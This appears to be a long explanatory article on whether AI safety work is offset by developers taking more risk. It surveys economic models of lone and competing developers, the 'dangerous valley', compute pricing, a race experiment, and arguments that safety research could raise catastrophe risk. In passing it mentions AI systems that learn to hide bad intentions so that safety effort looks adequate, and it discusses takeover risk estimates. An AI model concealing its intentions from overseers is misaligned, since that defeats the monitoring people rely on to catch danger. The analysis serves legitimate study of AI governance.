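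Faster progress, by contrast, makes each year of waiting achieve more, so the developer launches at a lower risk. If safety work cuts the risk by 20% a year instead of 10%, the risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 10%. A one-off gain also has its full effect if the starting risk is already below the threshold. A developer that would launch immediately at a risk of 15% can't launch any sooner when the risk falls to 7.5%, just as a developer at its ceiling can't raise C.

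### Safe uses and smaller accidents

In Trammell's formula, any capability level C above zero carries some risk of catastrophe. One commenter objected that some useful AI systems plainly carry none. Trammell answered that C = 0 can stand for the most capable system that is completely safe. The value of that system counts towards k, which makes a positive k more plausible.

He also tried a formula in which the first steps beyond the safe level add almost no danger, P = 1 − C<sup>2</sup>/S. With k = 0, the developer chooses C = √(S/3) and survival is two thirds for any S, so the developer's response again offsets the whole improvement. A 1% rise in S raises C by only about half a percent here, but that is enough to cancel the improvement. With k = 1, survival still declines as S rises, from 80% at S = 5 to 75% at S = 16, but more gently than in the main model.

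In both versions, the safe level stays fixed while safety work proceeds, but in reality it may move. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes a safety threshold that rises steadily, with no risk from systems at or below it. A developer can then raise capability as fast as the threshold rises, taking full advantage of every safety improvement without endangering anyone. However, it might prefer to raise capability faster than that.

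Fudenberg and Koh study two firms, but if the firms always move together, they amount to a single developer. Starting at the threshold, this developer does better by keeping to it than by racing forever if the danger of racing is at least (1 − g) times the profit growth from racing, where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the fastest possible development. If racing makes profits grow by 20% a year and disaster would strike at a constant rate, the developer should keep to the threshold when that rate is at least 10% a year for g = 0.5, or at least 4% for g = 0.8. When safety progress is faster, the developer gives up less profit growth by keeping to the threshold, because it can advance faster without taking any risk.

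Most accidents are also much smaller than an extinction, and a developer that survives one can have another. Safer technology can still change the developer's behavior a lot. Suppose the first task a company sells is worth 1 unit to it, and the value of each further task falls steadily to zero at the hundredth. An accident costs 100 units, and the company sells tasks until the next one is worth less than the expected cost of accidents from it. When one task in 125 causes an accident, the company sells 20 tasks and expects 0.16 accidents. At one in 200, it sells 50 tasks and expects 0.25 accidents. At one in 500, it sells 80 and expects 0.16, and at one in 1,000, it sells 90 and expects 0.09. As the technology gets safer, total accidents rise while fear of accidents is the main limit on sales, then fall once the company is running out of tasks worth doing.

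### Developers that follow other rules

A real company may not weigh capability against the risk of catastrophe the way developers do in these models. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes several ways a developer might decide. The developer might share the outsiders' concern but feel forced to hurry, in which case it would make the best trade-off it could. It might care much less, but agree to give up a fixed amount of usefulness to satisfy worried employees. Or it might adopt whatever measures please regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, whether or not those measures do much for safety.

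These rules lead to very different offsets. A developer that always gives up a fixed amount of capability keeps C the same when S rises, so nothing cancels the improvement. If the law instead limits risk by requiring a 90% chance of survival, the highest C it allows is about 0.105 × S. A company that wants to go as far as it can will then raise C by 1% for every 1% rise in S, which fully offsets the improvement whatever the value of k. A legal limit on capability works as a lower ceiling. With a cap of C = 1, raising S from 2 to 4 increases survival from 61% to 78%, and the developer can't raise C to cancel the gain.

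Redwood Research doubts that governments will set risk limits that constrain AI companies. It expects these companies to impose a roughly 10% or 20% yearly risk of AI takeover, and argues that a government that believed this would take far more drastic action than setting a limit. So a company that officially met a strict limit would more likely have underestimated its risk than reduced it.

Developers may also react to the danger they see rather than the actual danger. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* compares safety effort to a thermostat. Alarming incidents make companies and governments put more into safety, and as incidents become rarer, concern fades. The adjustment can be slow and jerky, and effort can settle at a level that looks adequate but isn't, for example if AI systems have learned to hide bad intentions. Most of this is crowding out, but a company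 whose concern has faded might also release more capable systems. On this account, it would respond most to safety work that prevents visible incidents and least to work that nobody notices.

### How large an offset Trammell expects

Despite his model, Trammell thinks offset is probably only partial in most cases. More than full offset requires both that life without the system is better than a catastrophe and that the developer is far below its ceiling, and he thinks the second condition often fails. Delays also help. He also points out that researchers who measure the effect of making something safer usually find at least some benefit.

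Trammell disagrees with people who assume that a rational response can cancel only part of a safety gain. When a commenter worried that readers would think the model obviously applied to AI, he added a statement that he didn't know whether the effect was large or small there. He guessed that fear was not holding developers back much in 2024, so there was little restraint for safety work to remove, but that this could well change. If developers become able to build systems that promise enormous benefits and carry large risks, they may stop far short of what they could build, and there would then be much more restraint for safety work to remove. The commenter thought much technical safety work would still help in that situation, because it gives different developers a shared picture of the danger and makes it less likely that an unusually optimistic one presses ahead.

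The delays that make safety work more valuable also make the offset hard to measure. If a researcher publishes a safety technique and releases have not sped up a month later, the researcher has learned very little about the long-run response.

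## When the developer gains and others bear the risk

A driver who uses better brakes to arrive sooner trades some safety for time. Offset measures only the lost safety, so even a full offset doesn't mean the brakes were worthless. Whether they did more good than harm depends on what the time is worth and on who faces the added danger.

### What people get for the safety they give up

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, some of whom switched to cars with airbags or anti-lock brakes. Neither device had a clear effect on collisions or injuries, and the researchers concluded that drivers had used the added safety to make faster trips. They stress that faster trips can still benefit society, though not in the way that supporters of the devices intended. But they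 had no data on how fast anyone drove. Their best estimate was that airbags cut the chance of an accident with evident injuries by about 20%, with a margin of error so wide that drivers could have offset all of the expected benefit or none of it.

The developer in *Notes on risk compensation* also gives up safety for something it wants. As before, S is the amount of safety work and k is how much better life without the system is than a catastrophe. The table shows what happens when the developer's k is 1. The last column is for someone who gains just as much from capability but whose k is 10.

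| S | Chance of survival | Developer's expected payoff | Expected payoff with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 61% | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 47% | 1.89 | 6.1 |

When the technology gets safer, the developer could keep its old capability level and have better odds of survival, so it raises capability only if it prefers the result. A developer that judges the danger correctly and has no rivals therefore can't lose from safer technology, even when survival becomes less likely. With k = 0 the offset is exactly 100%, but the developer's payoff still doubles from 0.74 to 1.47 as S goes from 2 to 4. If everyone had the same stakes as the developer, safety work would be worthwhile in that case even though it wouldn't make survival more likely.

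The person in the last column, whose stakes are ten times the developer's, loses each time. People with smaller stakes can lose too. When S goes from 1 to 2, anyone with a k above about 1.5 is worse off. Economists have a similar result about energy. People who heat more rooms after buying a more efficient heater are better off overall, unless the extra heating harms others, for example through pollution. In that case, the overall effect depends on whether the benefit or the harm is larger.

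A company has some reason to care about harm to its customers, because they will pay less for a dangerous product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Only the agencies pay for the accidents, but the provider still gains from making the language model safer because it can charge them more. It may invest too little, since the agencies keep part of the gain. The paper covers fairly minor errors, not catastrophes, and the incentive works only through people who buy something, because outsiders can't respond to the danger by paying less.

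### The dangerous valley

Pedestrians are in the same position when a safety device protects only the people inside a car. The economist Steven Peterson, whose study linked airbags with more aggressive driving, explains the driver's reasoning in Reason's *Subtle Impact* (1996): "An airbag allows me to drive more aggressively but not face any more risk." Other researchers have questioned his evidence, and the rental cars in his data may partly explain his results, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that evidence.

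Many of the harms people fear from AI would also fall on outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) adds that harms could fall on future generations, who cannot penalise a company today.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe how safety work can then backfire. They consider work on alignment, meaning how far an AI system acts as its developer intended. If alignment is very poor, even a selfish developer doesn't deploy the system, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. If alignment is very good, the developer deploys the system and society is mostly safe. They call the range in between the dangerous valley, where the system is safe enough for the developer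 to profit from deploying it but too dangerous for society to gain.

Suppose a developer gains 1 from deploying a system and would lose 20 in a catastrophe. Its expected gain is 1 minus 20 times the risk, so it deploys when the risk is below 5%. Society, including the developer, gains 2 and would lose 200, so it benefits only when the risk is below 1%.

| Risk of catastrophe | Developer's expected gain from deploying | Does it deploy? | Result for society |
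|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | No | 0 |
| 4.9% | +0.02 | Yes | −7.8 |
| 3% | +0.4 | Yes | −4 |
| 1% | +0.8 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.5% | +0.9 | Yes | +1 |

Safety work that cuts the risk from 10% to 3% makes society worse off by 4, because the developer then deploys a system it would otherwise have held back. Work that cuts the risk to 0.5% makes society better off by 1. Society loses the most, almost 8, if the work stops just below 5%, where the developer barely gains from deploying. Leonard Evans's feedback parameter can't describe this case. Nobody was using the system at the start, so engineers who assumed unchanged behaviour would expect no change in harm, which leaves no expected improvement to compare with the actual result.

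The valley exists here because the developer gets a larger share of society's gain (half) than it would bear of the loss (a tenth). If it got only a tenth of the gain, or 0.2, it would deploy when the risk was below 1%, as society would want. With less than a tenth of the gain, it would hold back some systems that society would be better off having. Guest and colleagues think developers may bear a smaller share of the risk than they get of the benefit, but did not try to estimate either share.

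*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models firms whose AI agents, if taken over by an attacker, could spread damage to customers and business partners. Such a firm may deploy less than it would if there were no danger, but still more than would be best for society, because it doesn't pay for all of the damage. Evidence that a developer fears an accident therefore doesn't show that it is cautious enough.

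### All-or-nothing and graded failures

The worked example assumes that each piece of safety work makes a catastrophe less likely. That may be wrong if a powerful system is either under control or not, so that a nearly successful attempt to control it is no better than a poor one. Hardly anyone would buy a household robot that sometimes injured children. Stopping the injuries would let the developer sell the robot, but it may not fix a deeper fault that appears only when the robot becomes much more capable.

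On this view, the value of further research depends on how hard the problem is and how much people have already done. One more project will probably not produce a solution if they are far from one, and it adds little if they are almost certain to find one anyway, so it matters most in between. The worst combination is a very hard problem that company leaders believe is easy, because research then makes the product look much more ready while doing little to prevent the catastrophe.

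In the worked example, deploying at an unchanged risk of 10% would give society an expected loss of 18, far more than deploying at 3%. But a developer that knew the risk was still 10% would not deploy, since it would expect to lose 1. All-or-nothing failure therefore does harm here when the developer wrongly believes the risk has fallen. The dangerous valley can arise even when the developer judges the risk correctly, because its stakes differ from society's.

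Graded failures are less worrying in one respect. If a system does less damage the closer it comes to doing what people want, every improvement helps once the system is in use. Small failures can also serve as warnings before larger ones. But graded failure doesn't remove the valley. Suppose the risk stays at 10% and safety work makes the catastrophe 70% less severe, so the developer would lose 6 and society 60. The developer now expects to gain 0.4, so it deploys. Society's expected loss is 4, the same as when the work made the catastrophe less likely.

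Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, makes a related argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Some safety problems are obvious to company leaders and governments, who are unlikely to allow deployment until they are solved. Others are obscure or hard to understand, and leaders may deploy a system without noticing them. Solving the obvious problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the hidden ones. Dai thinks that such work may do more harm than good, and that making a hidden problem obvious is almost as useful as solving it.

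One commenter doubted that obvious problems stop leaders from deploying AI. About a week after the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company that makes it. If leaders would deploy regardless, solving an obvious problem doesn't bring deployment forward. Dai also discusses alignment researcher Paul Christiano's reply that researchers may need to solve the obvious problems first to gain the knowledge and skills for the hidden ones. In that case, avoiding the obvious problems would delay work on both.

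### Getting across the valley

Guest and colleagues call work on alignment "extremely valuable" and don't conclude that people should stop doing it. They expect that governments and charities can reduce the dangers enough to make supporting it highly beneficial. They describe four ways it could backfire, roughly in order of how much harm they expect, though they say the ranking isn't rigorous. The dangerous valley comes third, after faster progress in capability and a false sense of security.

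One reason for optimism is that a large enough reduction in risk can benefit society even when a smaller one would harm it. Suppose a research project could reduce the risk from 10% to either 3% or 0.5%. Society loses 4 in the first case and gains 1 in the second, so the project is worthwhile on average only if it has more than an 80% chance of reaching 0.5%, which is a demanding standard for a single project. But once the developer is already deploying at 3%, further work that reaches 0.5% makes society better off by 5, and the developer's decision cannot cancel that gain.

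Safety work doesn't cause a system to enter the valley if the developer would have deployed it anyway. If the developer were going to deploy at 10%, perhaps because it misjudged the danger or feared a rival, cutting the risk to 3% would reduce society's loss from 18 to 4. The same research is then worth +14 instead of −4. Someone who doesn't know which case applies should favour the research if the chance that the developer would have deployed anyway is more than about 22%.

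Public statements by company leaders help little in judging that chance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. Anthropic continues to build more capable systems, but that doesn't necessarily show that it would accept a risk well above 5%. The estimate is not about any one release, and a leader can hold it while believing that the danger would be just as great without the company.

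Governments could also narrow the valley by changing what the developer stands to gain, or by taking the decision away from it. Guest and colleagues suggest licences that let a regulator block a deployment, and a "windfall clause" that makes developers share profits above a very high level. In the worked example, a developer that had to give away four fifths of its gain would keep 0.2 and deploy only if the risk were below 1%. They also want better security, so that a reckless company can't steal a system that a careful one has chosen not to deploy. But a regulator can make the same mistake as a developer if it approves a system because the risk has fallen, without asking whether it has fallen far enough. The mistake can also happen before deployment, since a sufficiently capable system might be dangerous during training.

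### When nobody can undo the harm

Society's threshold depends heavily on what counts as a loss. If a catastrophe would prevent all future generations from existing, and we count their lives, the loss might be 20,000 instead of 200. Society would then benefit from deployment only if the risk were below 0.01%, and deploying at 0.5% would be worth −98 instead of +1. The developer's loss may hardly change, because its owners and staff can't lose much more than their company and their lives. The valley therefore becomes far wider, and a safety improvement that was once enough to cross it now leaves the risk inside it.

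Some writers set the threshold higher. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on when to deploy very advanced AI, concludes that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Its author also warns that selfish people would accept more risk, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. Nick Bostrom goes further, finding that even high chances of catastrophe are often worth accepting if only people alive today count. If that is the right standard, society's threshold may be close to the developer's, and the valley may be narrow or absent. But Bostrom says he left out the perspective of someone who aims to minimise the risk to humanity's survival, and that perspective could favour a different deployment date.

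Passing through the valley to reach something better is also harder to justify if a catastrophe would be permanent. Suppose the figures in the worked example are yearly, and the developer deploys for two years at 3% risk before researchers reduce it to 0.5%. If people could recover from a catastrophe, eight years at 0.5% would make up for the expected loss of 8 in the first two years. If they couldn't, there would be about a 6% chance of never reaching those better years, and the original harm figure of 200 would have to include all the later benefits that people would miss. In either case, society would do better to have the research without the early deployment, because deploying in those two years would be expected to do more harm than good.

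Making developers pay for the harm they cause works less well when the harm is permanent. A fine of 80 after a catastrophe would raise the developer's loss from 20 to 100 and lower its threshold to society's 1%. But after an extinction, nobody could collect the fine, and the developer would have no use for the money. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes a deposit that the developer must pay before deployment and would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. In the worked example, any deposit above 1 would stop the developer from deploying without a certificate, because it would lose more than it could gain. The scheme then depends on how much risk the certifiers accept.

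A government could set that level directly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a cap on the chance of catastrophe in any month. As with other legal limits on risk, a company held back by the cap can use better safety research to move faster, but the regulator has chosen the level of risk. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a cap of 1% a month for each company. A company that stayed at that limit for 18 months would run a total risk of about 16%.

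Tighter control deprives customers of some AI services. In an illustrative scenario, Gan puts the risk at 75% if a company develops at full speed. It falls to 8% if the company first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then resumes development at the old pace, with spare computing power still going to safety. Under this second plan, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The 8% figure assumes safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet both its risk limit and its deadline. Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately, so a government would still have to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

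## How competition between developers changes the result

A developer without rivals takes more risk after a safety breakthrough only if it prefers the result. Competing developers, like racing drivers, have another reason to take more risk, because whoever holds back may lose to someone who doesn't. Competition can therefore lead developers to take enough extra risk to cancel out a safety improvement, leaving even them no better off.

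### The safety-performance tradeoff model

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modeled this in an August 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version with Trager, describes the model as firms competing to build a technology such as advanced AI. Each firm chooses how much performance to aim for, which corresponds to the capability level C. More performance gives a firm a better chance of beating its rivals and a larger benefit if nothing goes wrong, but also makes a disaster more likely.

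1. Each firm picks a point on a curve that shows how much safety it can have at each level of performance.
2. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so a system with the same performance is now safer.
3. Extra performance now costs less safety, so each firm moves along the curve towards more of it.
4. Each firm also expects its rivals to do this, and moves further to avoid falling behind.

Rivalry can cancel the whole gain, as a simplified race with invented figures shows. Two firms compete, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. The winner deploys its system, which is safe with probability e<sup>−C/S</sup>, where S is again the amount of safety work. The winner gains 1 if the system is safe, and each firm loses d in a catastrophe.

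When both firms have the same C, a firm that raises its own slightly improves its chance of winning at a rate of 1/(4C). Winning is worth 1 more than losing. The firm wins half the time, so the extra danger costs it (1 + d)/(2S), since a catastrophe takes away the prize and adds a loss of d. The firms stop where the two are equal:

1/(4C) = (1 + d)/(2S), which gives C = S/[2(1 + d)]

Each firm's C is proportional to S, so the chance of survival is the same however much safety work anyone does. With d = 1 and S = 4, both firms choose C = 1 and survival is 78%. If a breakthrough doubles S to 8, survival would rise to 88% if neither firm responded. But while its rival stays at C = 1, a firm does best by raising its own C to about 1.5. The rival then does best at about 1.8, and the two keep adjusting until both reach C = 2 and survival returns to 78%.

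Each firm still has an even chance of winning, and its expected payoff is 0.17, the same as before the breakthrough. The payoff would have been 0.32 if both had stayed at C = 1. A lone developer that offsets a safety improvement at least gets the extra capability it wanted. Here the firms want performance only because it helps them win, and neither gains an advantage when both have more. Customers might still benefit from a better product, and the firms might too if performance also made the prize larger.

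### Why small improvements help most where firms are reckless

As with the lone developer, safety improvements help once firms reach their ceiling, which Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary.

The table shows the chance of survival for three pairs of firms in the simplified race with a ceiling of C = 2 added. The pairs differ only in how much the firms would lose in a catastrophe.

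| S | Reckless firms (d = 0) | More cautious firms (d = 1) | Most cautious firms (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61% | 78% | 88% |
| 8 | 78% | 78% | 88% |
| 16 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 32 | 94% | 94% | 94% |

The reckless firms are already at the ceiling when S is 4, so every improvement helps. The most cautious firms are far below it, and survival doesn't improve until S passes 16. Modeling Cooperation likewise concludes from the full model that small improvements may be most useful where companies care little about safety, but that only the largest are guaranteed to help where companies are holding back.

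The cautious firms are at least as safe as the reckless ones in every row, so these results do not justify recklessness. Cautious firms have less to gain from a small breakthrough because their caution already provides the safety it would add.

The model omits the possibility that a breakthrough also raises the ceiling on C. If the research that takes S from 8 to 16 also lets firms reach C = 3, survival for firms with d = 1 rises to 83% instead of 88%. Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation in such cases, though probably less than among firms far below the ceiling.

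Safety work can even increase total risk in this model, but only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation calls these assumptions "quite restrictive" and therefore considers such an increase highly unlikely in practice. The exact full offset in the simplified race can also disappear if the improvement applies only at lower levels of performance. If a breakthrough doubles S only for systems with C up to 1, both firms stay at 1 and survival rises to 88%, because going further would mean giving up the new protection.

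Added risk-taking outweighed the benefit of safety work much more easily for a lone developer than for a firm in a race, because the lone developer could guarantee survival by deploying nothing. A firm in a race has no such guarantee to give up, since its rival may deploy anyway.

In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study two states that can either deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. They too find that safety improvements can raise the total risk at first, but that beyond some point every further improvement lowers it. More hostile states reach that point sooner, because they need less reassurance before they deploy the most capable version. Even so, hostility either makes the race more dangerous or has no effect on the danger.

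### The price of computing power

In these models a firm has one decision to make. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each firm buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A firm that spends X<sub>p</sub> on performance and X<sub>s</sub> on safety gets

p = B × X<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>

s = A × X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> × p<sup>−θ</sup>

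where p is its performance and s is its odds of avoiding a disaster, so that odds of 4 to 1 mean an 80% chance. A and B measure how productive its spending is, and α and β how quickly more computing power improves the results. The last parameter, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

Cheaper computing power lets firms buy more for both safety and performance. If α and β are both 0.5 and a firm quadruples both amounts, its performance doubles. Its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41% if θ is 0.5, but fall by half if θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical firms, a higher price for computing power makes everyone safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Giving firms more computing power for safety therefore doesn't ensure that they will be safer, because they can also use it to improve performance.

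When only one firm gets a discount, a small discount can make a disaster more likely, but a large enough one can make it as unlikely as anyone wants, because rivals can't keep up and the favoured firm can concentrate on safety. This depends on the prize having a fixed size, since a firm that valued performance for its own sake would keep pursuing more of it.

Helping the more careful firm can also backfire. If the careful firm thinks a disaster would be worse than its rival does, giving it a discount can lead the rival to cut corners to keep up, and the careful firm may not be able to make up for that. Discounts for the riskier firm sometimes work better, because they reduce the pressure on the firm most likely to cut corners. Helping the careful firm is more clearly right when its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, and when only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

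Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by solving the model numerically for many cases, but did not prove them mathematically. In the summary *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen doubts that changing prices is an especially promising way to improve safety, and suggests discounts for developers that pass a safety audit.

### An experiment with competing players

Risk compensation happens only if people respond to the level of danger. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether players in a race do so. They recruited people online, paired them and asked each to act for a company developing a technology.

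In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff, whatever the other player did. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared it.

Only players who won or tied risked a setback, in which they would lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that differed between groups. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

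The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

| Maximum risk | People | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no difference between them. They later added the 10% group, whose players chose Unsafe more often. However, 69% of those players were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in choices was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. The lower risk may therefore not explain why the 10% group chose Unsafe more often.

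Even at face value, the response offsets very little of the reduction in risk. For a winner who chooses Unsafe as often as the average player, lowering the maximum from 60% to 10% should cut the risk from 33.5% to 5.6% if choices stayed the same. With the extra Unsafe choices, it falls to 6.4%, which offsets about 3% of the expected reduction. This figure is rough because winners chose Unsafe more often than losers did.

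The rival's last move predicted a player's choices better than the level of risk did. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe, in a model that controlled for the player's own last choice and position. The association was weaker and just short of statistical significance in an analysis that accounted for some pairs consistently taking more risks than others.

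The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant and disappeared when the researchers left out first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han planned none of these analyses in advance and warn against treating the links as causal.

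If companies behaved like these players, a safer technology would lead to little extra risk-taking at first. But a company that did take more risk might lead its rivals to do the same, much as the two firms in the simplified race pushed each other from 1 to 2. The players also had only a few pounds at stake and could not harm anyone else, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a company would treat the risk of a shared catastrophe.

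### Safety knowledge and the speed of the race

In Gan's model of prizes and shared hazard, three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. As with a single developer, slowing down is safer only if what the labs learn in the meantime outweighs the longer exposure to their existing systems.

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger to make up for what the lab gives up. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe. In the main scenario, a month must remove 8.3 percentage points of it:

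- 0.25 points make up for receiving the profits later.
- 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates for all three.
- About 7.5 points make up for the lower chance of winning the commercial prize.

Labs that set a common pace would accept the delay for 0.25 points, because the prize would go to one of them anyway.

More productive safety research has two effects on the value of waiting. The labs learn more each month, but less danger remains for them to remove by waiting another month. At the labs' starting speed, the second effect is slightly larger. Waiting now removes slightly less than 8.3 points a month, so the labs speed up.

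| Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe at the original speed | Share of computing power spent on capability | Actual risk | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| Twice as high | 32% | 95% (the maximum) | 44% | 29% |

The offset is therefore partial, and it is smaller in the last row than in the row above because the labs cannot speed up any further.

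The labs respond in the opposite way, by slowing down, when safety research improves from a worse starting point. If research is only three quarters as productive as in the baseline, the labs learn so little by waiting that they race at the maximum speed, and the risk is 89%. Raising productivity to the baseline would cut the risk to 81% if they kept going at that speed. But they slow down, because waiting a month is now worthwhile, and the risk falls to 75%. Evans's feedback parameter f is about +0.8 in this case.

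These figures depend on an illustrative scenario. Gan assumed that the labs spend half their computing power on capability research and set the pull of the prize to match, so the model can't show how strongly the prize attracts real companies. The model also holds the amount of safety research constant, which excludes any crowding out.

### Does safety research handicap careful developers?

A forum essay from 2026, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, argues that safety research can backfire even if nobody responds to it by taking more risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The argument has four premises:

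1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster, because it attracts investment and helps with further research.
2. Cautious companies develop more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without a strong push for regulation, cautious companies adopt more of the new safeguards than reckless ones do.

If researchers show that more safeguards are necessary and no government enforces them, only the cautious companies slow down, and a reckless company eventually takes the lead. On this view, if there were little safety research, safeguards would slow cautious companies less and they could still win. The essay recommends spending more on advocacy and policy, ideally without cutting research.

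The premises support a claim about who leads, not about total risk. Suppose a cautious company has a 60% chance of leading and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, while a reckless one has a 40% chance of leading and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The total risk is 18%. Now suppose new safeguards halve the cautious company's risk to 5% but slow it down. The research raises total risk only if the cautious company's chance of leading falls below 48%. If the reckless company adopts enough of the safeguards to lower its own risk to 25%, the cautious company's chance of leading has to fall below 35%.

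Those figures are based on the assumption that only the leader can cause a catastrophe. If every company can cause one, safeguards at a cautious company that has fallen behind still protect people.

The essay's author thinks the second premise may be the weakest, and what the research produces matters a great deal. A longer list of tests slows down whoever runs them, but a more efficient way of running the same tests would narrow the gap by letting a cautious company move faster without becoming less careful. The breakthrough in the safety-performance tradeoff model is the second kind.

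Caution at one company can also slow the others. In Gan's model, when one lab cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce their share of such research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A common rule for all three could lower the risk to 6%. The labs in this model get faster as their AI improves, as the first premise requires, but investors can't move money to the leader.

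Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that having more firms makes the race riskier. In *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article about their work, they say that rivals should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to being careful. The commitment must be convincing because a rival that expects the careful firm to give in has no reason to wait.

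Anthropic's lead, which Schmied counts against the argument, is weak evidence because it concerns only one company. Also, according to the essay, the leading companies had similar capabilities when it appeared, but the gap will open later, when AI does more of the research.

Enforced standards would deal with uneven adoption but not with the race between labs. In Gan's model, when every lab has to raise its safety spending from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs take computing power away from customers and increase capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk falls to 54%. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development, so Gan expects it to leave the incentive to race unchanged.

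### Shared knowledge and the least cautious developer

The forum essay treats safety research as a burden that companies can refuse. But as a commenter on Trammell's essay replied, much of this research also gives developers a shared understanding of the danger, which can restrain the least worried developer.

Suppose a new system carries a 10% risk, and any of five developers would deploy it if they thought the risk was below 5%. If their estimates are 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%, the most optimistic developer deploys it. If shared research moves the estimates to 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%, nobody does. The average estimate is 10% in both cases, so the research prevents a deployment without making the developers more worried on average.

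Better information can also encourage deployment. If the true risk were 4% and everyone learned this, all five developers would deploy, including those who had been too pessimistic. Whether that is good depends on how much risk society should accept, which may be less than the developers' limit of 5%.

The reply applies to developers that are reckless by mistake. If a developer already understands the danger and accepts it, because it would lose little in a catastrophe or gain a great deal by winning, more evidence of the danger won't change its plans. According to the forum essay, financial pressure will make reckless companies reject even convincing research. The experiment somewhat supports this worry. Players could see their own risk build up on the screen, and those with a maximum risk of 90% still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

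Uneven adoption is less of a problem for research that measures danger than for safeguards, which reduce risk only at the companies that install them. A test that exposes a fault in one company's system can alert investors, customers and the government as well as the company itself.

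## The argument that safety work only makes an inevitable failure worse

In the models of single and competing developers, safety work backfires only if someone responds to it by taking more risk. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that it can backfire even if nobody does. They reason that if an AI system is certain to fail sooner or later, safety measures only postpone the failure until the system is powerful enough to do more damage. They know most people will find this hard to believe, and they challenge readers to say which premise is false.

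### The doomed climber

The argument begins with a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up when she asks a bystander for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, but a fall from much higher would kill her, so the bystander would be wrong to give her the chalk.

The AI version has four premises:

1. **Certain failure:** a safety failure will occur.
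2. **Getting worse:** the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison:** we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. **Common decency:** if we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

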